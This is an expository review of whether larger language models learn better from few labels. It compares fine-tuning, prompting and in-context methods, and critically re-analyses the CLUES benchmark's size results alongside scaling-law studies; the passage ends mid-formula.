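# Does Model Size Help Few-Shot Learning? Scaling with Many Labels and with Few

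## Models, labels and the ways of adapting one to the other

Few-shot learning means teaching a machine learning model a new task from very few labelled examples. A label is the right answer that a person has attached to an example, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In work on language, few-shot learning nearly always starts from a model that has already trained on a large body of unlabelled text, so the labels are only needed to adapt it. Larger models usually beat smaller ones when they can train on thousands of labels. The advantage is less clear with ten to thirty labels. Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CLUES*, found no consistent benefit from size in that range when they adapted models in the most common way. Other ways of adapting a model differ in how much it must learn from the labels.

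### Pre-training and the families of models

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A model's size is its number of parameters. Each training step gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Pre-training needs no human labels, because developers can hide part of a passage and train the network to predict it. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token in its context.

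The main families of models differ in what they are trained to predict. BERT is an encoder, which is good at judging a text but does not write one. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, chose 15% of the tokens in a collection of books and English Wikipedia, masked most of them, and trained the network to predict the chosen tokens from the words on both sides. They trained versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters. T5 has an encoder to read the text and a decoder to write an answer. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, cut short spans out of web pages and trained T5 to write the missing spans, at sizes up to 11 billion parameters. GPT, from OpenAI, and Gemma, from Google, have only a decoder, which predicts the next token from the ones before it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020),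 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

Models differ in more than size. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, a later encoder of much the same design, both have around 350 million parameters, but Raffel and colleagues estimate that BERT was pre-trained on roughly 137 billion tokens and RoBERTa on roughly 2.2 trillion. The gain from size is the difference in score between a larger and a smaller model adapted in the same way on the same labels. Comparing two sizes from one family measures this gain most cleanly.

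### One film review, five methods

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) uses the review "No reason to watch it." as an example. The task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative.

Classic fine-tuning puts a new output layer, the head, on top of the pre-trained network. BERT's input always begins with a special marker token, whose vector after the last layer represents the whole text. The head multiplies that vector by a grid of weights with one row per class, which gives scores for "positive" and "negative". A softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities adding up to one, gives the prediction. Training then changes the head and every pre-trained weight together. With two classes and vectors of 1,024 numbers, the head has only 2,048 weights. But those weights start at random, so the model has to learn from the labelled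 examples to connect the first row with the idea of a good film.

Prompt-based fine-tuning does without the new head. It adds an unfinished sentence to the review, so that the input becomes "No reason to watch it. It was ___." An encoder already has a layer that scores every word in its vocabulary as a filler for the blank, since that was its job in pre-training. The added text with its blank is the template. The verbaliser maps each class to a word, here positive to "great" and negative to "terrible". In the notation of Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, slightly simplified, if $s(w)$ is the score of word $w$ at the blank and $v(y)$ is the word for class $y$, the probability of that class is

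$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(v(y))}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(v(y'))}}$$

The sum runs over the classes only, so the prediction does not change if the model scores "boring" above both label words. Training adjusts all the pre-trained weights, as in classic fine-tuning, but adds no new ones. Schick and Schütze then use several such models to label a large pool of unlabelled text and train a final classifier on it, a step that Gao and colleagues leave out.

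Soft prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) place a short run of extra vectors, which need not correspond to real words, before the review's token vectors and train only those. Training works back through the frozen network to calculate how a small change in each number would alter the loss, and adjusts the vectors until the model writes the right label. For the 11-billion-parameter T5, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. The paper's default of 100 vectors contains about 410,000, a tiny fraction of the model's size.

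Text-to-text fine-tuning trains the model to write the answer. Raffel and colleagues would turn the review into "sst2 sentence: No reason to watch it.", where "sst2" is the name of the dataset, and train T5 to output the word "negative". Training can change every weight and adds no new layer. The model can write anything, and an output that matches no label counts as wrong. The same method works for a decoder such as Gemma, which learns to continue the review with its label. Training all the weights of a big decoder takes a lot of computation, so practitioners often keep them fixed and train a small correction to them. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) describes the most widely used version, LoRA, which builds the correction to a grid of weights by multiplying two much narrower grids.

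The border between text-to-text and prompt-based fine-tuning is not sharp. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) puts T5 and the method of Schick and Schütze in the same category, because both train the model on inputs with a fixed piece of added text. Schick and Schütze disagree because they consider T5's prefixes too far from natural language to suit few-shot learning. Their view has some merit, since "It was ___" comes close to stating the task, while "sst2 sentence:" probably means very little to a model that has not yet trained on it.

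In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The prompt holds some reviews with their labels, then the new review without a label, and the model continues the text. The examples affect only that one calculation. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, so Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples.

| Method | What training changes | What is new | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
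| Classic fine-tuning | Head and all pre-trained weights | A head with random starting weights | Nothing |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | All pre-trained weights, including the word-prediction layer | No weights; a template and a verbaliser | Nothing |
| Soft prompt tuning | The prompt vectors | The prompt vectors | The whole pre-trained model |
| Text-to-text fine-tuning | All pre-trained weights, or a LoRA correction | No output layer | Nothing, or the original weights under LoRA |
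| In-context learning | Nothing | No weights; labelled examples in the prompt | The whole pre-trained model |

Models from the same family can be adapted in different ways. Raffel and colleagues designed T5 for text-to-text fine-tuning, Lester and colleagues froze it and trained soft prompts, and Mukherjee and colleagues applied classic fine-tuning to it.

The same name can also refer to different methods. Lester and colleagues use "prompt tuning" to mean soft prompt tuning, in which the model is frozen. Mukherjee and colleagues use it to mean prompt-based fine-tuning, in which the prompt is fixed and the model changes. Liu and colleagues call the first "fixed-LM prompt tuning" and the second "fixed-prompt LM tuning" (LM for language model), which are accurate names but very easy to misread. A reader who mixes up the two will attribute a result about model size to a method that was not tested.

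### How many labels is "few"?

Full supervision means training on a task's whole labelled set, usually thousands of examples or more. Among the datasets Devlin and colleagues used to fine-tune BERT, the film reviews have 67,000 training labels. MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, has 392,000. RTE, a similar task, has 2,500.

The few-shot setting means adapting a model with very few labels, here about 10 to 100. Brown and colleagues use "few-shot" only for in-context learning, but most of the literature applies it to trained models too. A few labels may not be enough to identify the task. In an example from Schick and Schütze, a delighted pizza review has one label, and a complaint that better sushi costs half as much has another. A third review calls the pizza average and not worth the price. It belongs with the second if the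 labels track whether the text mentions prices, but the two labeled examples aren't enough to tell whether they do.

Label counts also mislead, because some papers give the total and others the number per class. Mukherjee and colleagues use 10, 20 or 30 labels in total for classification. Gao and colleagues use 16 per class, which makes 32 for the film reviews and 48 for three-way MNLI. On a ten-topic task, 16 per class would be 160 labels, whereas 10 in total would average one per topic. Labels used to choose settings such as the learning rate should also be counted. Gao and colleagues use a development set as large as the training set, which brings their MNLI total from 48 labels to 96. Mukherjee and colleagues provide no separate development set.

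Giving the number of labels as a percentage of the dataset is even more misleading. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 1.28 million labelled training images, so one per cent of it is roughly 12,800 labels, or about 13 per class. That is few-shot per class, but far too many labels to be few-shot in total.

### Reading a score

Chance level is the score of a model that has learned nothing about the task. When classes are equally common, it is one divided by the number of classes, so it is 50% for the film reviews, 33% for MNLI and 10% for ten topics. If 70% of the reviews were positive, a model could score 70% by always answering "positive", so *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) describes the starting point of learning as "best" guessing. If a small and a large model both score at chance level, that is only weak evidence that size doesn't help, because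 the larger one may have learned far more about language but had no way to connect it to the labels. Random guessing also won't always score exactly 50% on the reviews. On a test set of 210, the standard deviation of its score is about 3.5 percentage points, so 46% and 54% are both unremarkable.

A second source of noise is the choice of training examples. Ten reviews drawn at random may be clear and varied, or they may all be sarcastic. Gao and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues both draw five training samples and report the mean score with its standard deviation. Suppose that deviation is 5 points for each model. The mean of five runs then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two models' means has a standard error of about 3.2 points if their runs vary independently. A 2-point gain from size would be almost no evidence that the larger model is better.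 Some papers instead report the best of several runs, which favors unstable methods because a wider spread produces a higher maximum.

With more labels the error usually falls, though not to zero. The error floor is the lowest error a given model reaches however many labels it gets. Part of it comes from the data: *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) gives mislabelled examples as a likely cause. Another part comes from the limits of the model. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) sets out a much-used formula for pre-training loss that keeps the two apart:

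$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of pre-training tokens (not labels), and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to measurements. As $D$ grows without limit, the last term approaches zero, and the loss of a model of size $N$ approaches $E + A/N^{\alpha}$. The constant $E$ is there because text itself is partly unpredictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ shrinks as the model grows, so under this formula a larger model has a lower loss floor.

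This is an example of a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts error or loss from model size, number of examples or both. The simplest kind for labels says that the error above the floor is a power of the number of labels $n$:

$$\text{error}(n) - \text{floor} = A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into $\log(\text{error} - \text{floor}) = \log A - \alpha \log n$, which is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on logarithmic axes. A tenfold increase in labels multiplies the excess error by $10^{-\alpha}$, so the excess falls by almost exactly half when $\alpha$ is 0.3 and by about a fifth when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

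The line is straight only after the floor is subtracted from the error. With a floor of 5%, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 and an error of 25% at 100 labels, the error falls to 15% at 1,000 labels and 10% at 10,000. The first tenfold increase in labels cuts the error by 40% and the second by a third, so a plot of the raw error bends. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that papers often fit a straight line to such curves anyway, and that subtracting the floor first requires a very accurate estimate of it.

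A learning curve follows a power law over only part of its length. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows a curve that begins on a plateau, where the model is making best guesses, then follows the power law, and flattens again at the error floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions because the slope can change from one regime to another. With ten or thirty labels, a model may well still be on the first plateau, where a law fitted to thousands of labels is of little use.

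### Two senses of "size helps"

"Larger models are better few-shot learners" can mean that larger models score higher when labels are few, or that they learn more from those few labels. Suppose a small model scores 60% on the film reviews with no labels and 70% with thirty, while a large one goes from 75% to 85%. The large model leads by 15 points at thirty labels, but it had the same lead with none, and both models improved by 10 points, so the claim is true here only in the first sense.

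Under classic fine-tuning, the two claims are nearly the same. With no labels the head is random, so models of every size start around chance, and any score above chance comes from training on the labels. When a method poses the task in words, such as "It was ___", a model may do well before any training on labels, so its score with no labels, the zero-shot score, has to be measured separately. Brown and colleagues do this for GPT-3 and compare both the scores and the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results across model sizes.

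Even the gap in accuracy needs careful interpretation, because equal gains in points can remove different shares of the errors. A rise from 60% to 62% removes a twentieth of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 92% removes a fifth. A model that starts high also has less room to improve. For in-context learning, "learn" may not be the right word, since Brown and colleagues leave open whether the examples teach GPT-3 a new task or only help it recognise one from pre-training.

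## The 2021 benchmark that found no consistent benefit from size

In November 2021, Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft Research published CLUES, the Constrained Language Understanding Evaluation Standard. Earlier benchmarks such as GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI, gave models thousands of labels, and the best models had caught up with people on many of these benchmarks. People can do most such tasks after a few examples, so the team compared people and models that had seen the same 10, 20 or 30 examples. The models differed in other ways besides size, and the team did not choose them to isolate the effect of size.

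### Six tasks in one format

CLUES has two classification tasks, SST-2 with film reviews and MNLI with sentence pairs. In its two entity recognition tasks, CoNLL03 and WikiANN, the model has to find every person, organisation and place that a passage names. The last two tasks test reading comprehension. SQuADv2 has questions about Wikipedia passages, and some of the questions have no answer. In ReCoRD, each statement about a news article is missing a name.

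Within each of a task's five training splits, the 20 examples include the first 10, and the 30 include all 20. All five splits share one test set, with 210 items for each classification task, 200 for each reading task and 600 for each entity task. The test sets are small because the researchers wanted people to answer the same items as the models, and they were paying three annotators for each item. The number of training labels is less clear for entity recognition. The paper gives 30 as the total for every task, but it also describes drawing 30 for each type of name, which would make the total 90.

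All six tasks have the same format. The model receives a text and a question, and its answer is a set of spans, stretches of words copied from either. For a film review the question is "positive or negative?" and the model has to pick out one of those words. The score, S1, compares the predicted spans with the correct ones. If $p$ is the share of predicted spans that are correct and $r$ is the share of correct spans that the model found, then

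$$S1 = \frac{2}{1/p + 1/r}$$

A model that finds one of two names and adds no wrong ones has $p = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, so it scores 0.67. If the correct set is empty and the model also returns nothing, it scores 1. If there is otherwise no match, it scores 0. On the classification tasks, S1 is accuracy.

Classic fine-tuning therefore needed an unusual head. The head has two vectors with random starting weights, instead of one row of weights per class. One vector scores each token as the start of the answer and the other scores it as the end. The probability of a span is the product of its start and end probabilities. To classify a review, the model has to learn from the same 10 to 30 labels both that the answer is a word in the question and which word is right.

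The team applied this method to BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, T5-large and DeBERTa-large, a newer encoder with 400 million parameters. They also tried prompt-based fine-tuning on the four encoders, but only for SST-2 and MNLI. For this they used the templates and verbalisers of Gao and colleagues and added some labelled examples to the input. A simple version of prompting for entity recognition scored close to random. They tested GPT-3 with in-context learning on the same two tasks, because the inputs of the other four tasks were too long.

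Mukherjee and colleagues deliberately left out a development (validation) set. They followed *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, in which Perez, Kiela and Cho object that earlier work tuned its "few-shot" models on many held-out examples. Mukherjee's team fixed the learning rate and the length of training in advance and used the same settings for every model.

### What the models scored

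The first table gives mean accuracy on the classification tasks.

| Model | Parameters | SST-2, classic, 30 labels | SST-2, prompt-based, 30 labels | SST-2, classic, all labels | MNLI, classic, 30 labels | MNLI, prompt-based, 30 labels | MNLI, classic, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110M | 53.6 | 79.4 | 98.1 | 35.4 | 42.5 | 81.6 |
| BERT-large | 336M | 55.4 | 82.7 | 99.1 | 33.3 | 45.3 | 80.9 |
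| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 53.2 | 90.2 | 98.6 | 34.0 | 61.6 | 85.5 |
| DeBERTa-large | 400M | 47.7 | 88.4 | 100.0 | 26.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |
| T5-large | 770M | 52.3 | not tried | 97.6 | 36.8 | not tried | 85.9 |

On the other four tasks, the team used only classic fine-tuning. Each cell of the second table gives the S1 score with 30 labels, then with all labels.

| Model | CoNLL03 | WikiANN | SQuADv2 | ReCoRD |
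|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 51.3 / 89.3 | 62.8 / 88.8 | 32.6 / 76.3 | 13.1 / 54.4 |
| BERT-large | 51.3 / 89.8 | 62.5 / 91.0 | 35.3 / 81.8 | 14.9 / 66.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 44.7 / 93.2 | 48.4 / 91.2 | 43.5 / 89.4 | 16.0 / 80.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 48.2 / 93.6 | 58.3 / 91.1 | 38.7 / 90.0 | 21.1 / 80.7 |
| T5-large | 51.2 / 92.2 | 62.4 / 87.4 | 43.7 / 87.2 | 12.0 / 77.3 |

With all labels, scores mostly rise with model size. The SQuADv2 score rises from 76.3 for BERT-base to 90.0 for DeBERTa-large, and the ReCoRD score from 54.4 to 80.7. However, T5-large scores lower than DeBERTa-large on all six tasks despite having nearly twice as many parameters, and BERT-large scores slightly lower than BERT-base on MNLI.

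With 30 labels and classic fine-tuning, even that loose order disappears. The models score between 47.7 and 55.4 on SST-2, where chance is 50, and between 26.7 and 36.8 on MNLI, where chance is 33. Mukherjee and colleagues write that they "do not observe any consistent trend" with size under classic fine-tuning on most tasks. Extra labels didn't reliably help. T5-large's MNLI score fell from 39.8 with 10 labels to 36.8 with 30.

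Prompt-based fine-tuning did much better with the same labels. On SST-2 it reached 79.4 with BERT-base, 82.7 with BERT-large and 90.2 with RoBERTa-large. The paper concludes that bigger models tend to perform better on the two tasks where the team tried this method. *You get what you measure*, a Microsoft Research blog post announcing the benchmark, repeats both findings about size but doesn't mention that the second comes from two tasks.

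People scored far higher than the models on most tasks. On ReCoRD, the annotators averaged 91.9 after 30 examples, while the best model with 30 labels scored 21.1. The human scores are noisy too. On MNLI, one group of three annotators scored 78.6 after 20 examples, but a different group of three scored only 69.4 after 30. The second group had done better on the 20 practice examples that both groups saw, so they were probably not just worse annotators. The team suspects that the last ten examples confused them.

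### Scores at chance cannot show a benefit from size

Under classic fine-tuning with 30 labels, all five models score roughly at chance on SST-2 and MNLI, so their similar scores are only weak evidence about size. They show that the larger models did not rise above chance with fewer labels than the smaller ones, which is a much narrower finding than "size does not help few-shot learning".

*LiST* (Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), by a team that included four of the CLUES researchers, also supports the narrower finding, with a better design. Its experiment used ordinary classification heads, trained the models for far longer, tested them on 9,815 MNLI pairs and compared two sizes from one family. With 30 labels in total, RoBERTa-base scored 38.2 and RoBERTa-large 38.0 under classic fine-tuning, so the tie in CLUES isn't just a product of its small test set or its odd head. With 100 labels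 the larger model led by 49.1 to 45.3, although its five runs had a standard deviation of 6.6. With 500 it led by 73.9 to 61.3. The gap between the sizes grew as the models' scores rose further above chance.

Some of the CLUES scores are well below chance. With 20 labels, DeBERTa-large averaged 40.8 on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 22.6 across the five splits. Four runs at 51% and one at zero would produce almost the same result, with a mean of 40.8 and a standard deviation of 22.8. An ordinary two-class head is very unlikely to score zero, since it would have to get every review wrong, but a span head can easily do so by selecting text other than "positive" or "negative". RoBERTa-large shows the same pattern with 10 labels, averaging 38.4 with a standard deviation of 21.7.

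The CLUES figures alone are weak evidence for another of the paper's findings, that larger models vary more between training splits under classic fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large have the biggest spreads on SST-2, but each probably comes from one failed run. T5-large, the largest of the five models, was fairly steady on the same task, with standard deviations between 1.8 and 3.2, and with 30 labels BERT-base had a spread of 5.5, more than twice that of BERT-large. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) also found that a larger fine-tuned model varies more than a smaller one when labels are limited, but less when there are enough. Under prompt-based fine-tuning, the CLUES paper reports the opposite pattern, with less variance in larger models, except for DeBERTa-large.

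### Credit for empty answers

BERT-base scores 51.3 on CoNLL03 with 10, 20 and 30 labels, with a standard deviation of zero each time, and 62.8 on WikiANN at all three counts. According to a footnote in the paper, a model would get these scores by returning nothing every time. Many test passages contain no name of the type in question, so the correct answer for them is the empty set. These passages make up 51.3% of the CoNLL03 test set and 62.8% of the WikiANN test set.

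Returning no names is therefore a strong strategy. No model beats it on either task with any of the three label counts, and a model that starts returning names loses points until it becomes fairly good at finding them. RoBERTa-large scores 44.7 on CoNLL03 with 30 labels, which is lower than BERT-base, but it must have returned some names to score that low. It may have learned more about the task than BERT-base did.

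SQuADv2 probably has the same problem, because some of its questions have no answer. BERT-base scores 46.0 with 10 labels, 34.9 with 20 and 32.6 with 30. Its score with 10 labels is higher than any model's with 30. It more likely began to offer answers and got most of them wrong than became worse at reading with more labels.

The effect also shows up in the overall ranking. On the leaderboard Microsoft keeps with the code, the six-task averages for classic fine-tuning with 30 labels range from 40.0 to 43.1. T5-large comes first, followed by BERT-large, BERT-base, DeBERTa-large and RoBERTa-large. Without the two entity tasks, RoBERTa-large moves from last place to first with an average of 36.7, and T5-large is second with 36.2. Because removing two tasks changes the order this much, the ranking is weak evidence for or against a benefit from size.

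The leaderboard also makes the averages look noisier than they are. It lists BERT-base at 41.5 ± 9.2, but 9.2 is the standard deviation of the sum of the model's six task scores. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is a sixth of that, about 1.5 points.

ReCoRD is the one task where size may have helped. DeBERTa-large rose from 15.7 with 10 labels to 21.1 with 30, and BERT-base rose from 10.3 to 13.1. The 8-point gap between them at 30 labels is larger than differences between training splits would easily produce. But the two models belong to different families, so size may not explain the gap, and T5-large stayed at 12.

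### What 200 test items can detect

The usual standard error for an accuracy $\theta$ measured on $N$ items is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{N}}$$

With 210 items and an accuracy near 50%, a 95% confidence interval extends almost 7 points to either side. All five models score within 7 points of chance on SST-2 with classic fine-tuning and 30 labels. Averaging over five training splits removes some of this error but not all of it, because every run uses the same 210 items.

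Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated test results in *Position* to show that the formula becomes unreliable with few items. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula is least reliable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. DeBERTa-large got all 210 reviews right with full supervision, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that its true accuracy is certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 98.2% to 100%, which includes BERT-large's 99.1% and RoBERTa-large's 98.6%.

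A comparison of two models can be more precise than these intervals suggest, because both answer the same items and only the items that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in their scores. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, used this to estimate the smallest true difference that a test set has an 80% chance of detecting. For WNLI, a GLUE task with 147 test items, they estimated 5.3 points when the baseline model already scores 94.5%. Weaker models disagree more often, which makes differences harder to detect. If exactly one of two models is right on 30% of the items, a single run of each on 210 items can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more.

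By that standard, many of the gaps in CLUES are too small to interpret. BERT-large trails BERT-base by 0.7 points on MNLI with all labels, but that is a difference of one or two test items, so it isn't evidence that size hurts. BERT-large's 11.6-point lead on ReCoRD with all labels is probably real. Its 5.5-point lead on SQuADv2 is less certain, although BERT-large also leads on most of the other tasks.

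### The fixed training recipe

Classic fine-tuning ran for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, with batches of up to 32 examples for most models. All 30 labeled examples for SST-2 or MNLI fit into one batch, so each epoch was a single weight update. Training therefore had about 20 updates, which is very few for a head with random starting weights. Prompt-based fine-tuning also ran for 20 epochs, but in batches of 8, which makes about 80 updates with 30 labels. It also used a learning rate one fifth as large and included extra examples in its input. The gap between the two methods in CLUES therefore has several possible causes besides the prompt.

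Other researchers got much higher scores with classic fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues brought RoBERTa-large to 81.4 on SST-2 with 32 labels in total and an ordinary head, while CLUES reports 53.2 with 30 labels. They tuned their settings on another 32 labels, but this explains little of the difference, because they still got 79.5 after 250 updates when they took settings from earlier work and used no validation data. Wang and colleagues got 65.0 with 30 labels, with a standard deviation of 11.5. They also had no validation set, and they trained for 400 epochs in batches of 4. With the same number of labels, they reached 90.2 on Subj, where the model judges whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

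So on easy tasks, 30 labels can be enough for classic fine-tuning to get well above chance. Comparing model sizes on those tasks would be more informative than any comparison in CLUES, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report one for classic fine-tuning on SST-2 or Subj. On MNLI, which is harder, both sizes of RoBERTa still scored near 38 after much longer training.

Mukherjee and colleagues checked how much the missing validation set mattered. They trained BERT-base on 10 SST-2 labels, used one of the other splits to choose the best point in training, and found accuracy 7% higher than the 46.2 in their main results. The new score is about 49 if they meant 7% of 46.2, or about 53 if they meant 7 percentage points, and either is still about chance. The check also used 20 labels instead of 10, and the leaderboard's rules forbid submissions from using another split in this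 way.

Some results with all labels are also odd. Classic fine-tuning took RoBERTa-large to 98.6 on the 210 SST-2 reviews in CLUES, while Wang and colleagues got 95.2 on 872 reviews. Prompt-based fine-tuning with all labels scored only 93.8 on the CLUES sample, yet Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods under full supervision. The CLUES reviews may happen to be easy, but that wouldn't explain the gap between the methods, so something else in the set-up probably differed, perhaps the training data.

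### Size and pre-training vary together

BERT-base and BERT-large are the only two models in CLUES from the same family. In every other size comparison, the models also differ in pre-training data, training objective or network design.

In the prompt-based results on MNLI with 30 labels, BERT-large is 2.8 points ahead of BERT-base, which has a third of its parameters. RoBERTa-large beats BERT-large by 16.3 points with only about 6% more parameters. RoBERTa's much longer pre-training probably explains that jump, since the difference in size is too small to plausibly account for it. The pattern on SST-2 is similar but weaker, with BERT-large 3.3 points ahead of BERT-base and RoBERTa-large 7.5 points ahead of BERT-large.

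Gao and colleagues made the same comparison with 16 labels per class. On SNLI, a task like MNLI, prompt-based fine-tuning scored 59.2 with BERT-large and 77.2 with RoBERTa-large. With classic fine-tuning, BERT-large scored 51.4 and RoBERTa-large scored 48.4. RoBERTa's better pre-training therefore added 18 points with prompts but didn't help with classic fine-tuning. A comparison of CLUES models that differ in both size and pre-training will tend to show the same pattern, with an apparent benefit from size only when prompts are used, even if size itself has no effect.

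Comparing BERT-base with BERT-large gives a clearer answer, but the evidence is weak. With prompts, BERT-large scores higher in five of the six combinations of task and label count, and is 0.7 points behind on SST-2 with 10 labels. The six results aren't independent, because the training sets are nested and the test items are the same throughout. Counting only the variation between training splits, the 3.3-point lead on SST-2 with 30 labels is about one standard error, and the 2.8-point lead on MNLI is about 1.7 standard errors. CLUES alone does not establish that size helps under prompt-based fine-tuning, although Wang and colleagues find a gain within the RoBERTa and T5 families.

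The GPT-3 results can't show whether size helps. GPT-3 is about 490 times the size of RoBERTa-large, but Mukherjee and colleagues tested only one version of it and used a different method, so they had no smaller model tested the same way to compare it with. On SST-2, GPT-3 scored 85.9 with 10 examples in the prompt, 92.0 with 20 and 91.0 with 30. The score with 30 is above the annotators' 83.7 and about level with the 90.2 that RoBERTa-large reached with prompt-based fine-tuning. On MNLI, GPT-3 scored 33.5, 33.1 and 33.2.

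The paper describes those MNLI answers as random guesses, but GPT-3 was probably giving nearly the same answer to every pair of sentences. Random guessing on 210 items would make the score vary by about 3.3 points from one split to the next, and with 30 examples it varied by 0.2. The result looks more like a problem with the prompt than a measure of how well a model of that size can learn the task. Even the SST-2 result may depend on the set-up. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 30 labelled examples and the same template and label words as their fine-tuned models, it averaged 79.7, more than 11 points below its CLUES score.

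## Why larger models improve when labels are plentiful

With full supervision, the CLUES scores mostly rose with model size, although the models also differed in pre-training. Studies that compare several sizes of one model family find a much steadier rise. The usual explanation is that a larger model learns more about language in pre-training, and that with plentiful labels, nearly all of this advantage shows up in its score.

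### From pre-training loss to a test score

A larger network has more parameters to store the patterns of text, so it predicts missing words better after the same training. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained the standard sizes of T5 on the same web text for the same number of steps. The pre-training loss fell from 2.02 with 61 million parameters to 1.43 with 11.3 billion. After text-to-text fine-tuning on a mixture of 17 language tasks, the smallest model averaged 73.6 and the largest 85.2, and each size beat the one below it.

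Better prediction helps with other tasks because it depends on distinctions that those tasks also need. For example, a small model's vector for the review "I expected to hate it, and I didn't" might mostly reflect the word "hate", which would place the review among the negative ones. The model would then have to learn about negation from the labels before it could classify the review correctly. A larger model that learned to track negation in pre-training already places the review in a different region, so it only has to learn from the labels that this region is "positive".

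Plentiful labels make this last step easy. For three-way MNLI, the head on BERT-large has 3,072 weights, and the full training set has almost 130 labels for each of them. This ratio is only a rough guide, because training also adjusts the pre-trained weights, but it suggests the head no longer limits the score. Most of the remaining error then comes from distinctions the network does not make, and a larger network makes more of these distinctions.

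Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) provide some of the cleanest evidence on size in *Seq vs Seq*. They trained the Ettin family, which has an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, on the same data with nearly the same recipe. They then fine-tuned the models on full training sets.

| Parameters | Layers | Encoder, GLUE average | Encoder, MNLI | Decoder, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 7 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
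| 32M | 10 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 80.4 |
| 68M | 19 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 83.9 |
| 150M | 22 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 85.6 |
| 400M | 28 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 88.2 |
| 1B | 28 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 89.9 |

Every step up in size raises every score in the table. The largest encoder makes 60% fewer errors on MNLI than the smallest. However, the 150-million-parameter encoder beats the 400-million-parameter decoder, so the type of model can matter more than a nearly threefold difference in size.

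The exact scores are probably a little high, because Weller and colleagues tried 160 combinations of settings for each model and reported the best score on each task. They did this at every size, so it is unlikely to explain the trend. The scores may also understate the gain from the last increase in size, because the 1B models were trained on only a third as much text as the others.

In *Beyond IceBERT*, Einarsson (2026) found a similar trend with Icelandic encoders. On a test of judging whether a sentence is acceptable Icelandic, the score rose from 67.5 with 136 million parameters to 73.4 with 378 million and 78.6 with a billion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Accuracy at tagging parts of speech rose only from 97.4% to 98.0%, since even the smallest model was close to 100%.

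Einarsson trained each Icelandic model on 80 tokens per parameter, so the larger models also had more training text. The extra text probably does not explain the whole gain. A 378-million-parameter model trained on about 60 billion tokens scored 73.4 on acceptability, 5.2 points below the billion-parameter model, which was trained on 80 billion. But these are single pre-training runs, and when Einarsson repeated one, the acceptability score changed by 3.1 points.

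Full supervision doesn't guarantee a visible gain from size. In Icelandic WinoGrande, a model must choose which of two nouns a sentence refers to, so chance is 50%. The three models scored 50.1, 48.9 and 59.2. Without the largest model, these results would have looked like evidence that size does not help, for the same reason that the chance-level scores in CLUES do.

Researchers have less direct evidence that better internal features cause the improvement, but one of Einarsson's experiments suggests they might. Some of the Icelandic models started from the weights of an English Ettin encoder, which improved their question answering. Einarsson then kept the English model's inner layers but replaced its word vectors with random ones. With the smallest amount of Icelandic text, the inner layers alone preserved 50% of the improvement at 12 million parameters, 74% at 25 million and 93% at 59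 million. So in the larger models, more of the useful knowledge seems to lie in the inner layers than in the word vectors. The percentages are noisy, since each is a ratio of two small differences.

### How much data a larger model replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pre-training in units of data. They trained decoders of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch (with random initial weights) and some after pre-training on English text. Fine-tuning on Python needs no human labels or new output head, because the model continues to predict the next token.

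Suppose a pre-trained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on $D_F$ characters of Python. A model of the same size that starts from scratch needs more Python to reach that loss, and the extra amount, $D_T$, is the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, the team found that

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

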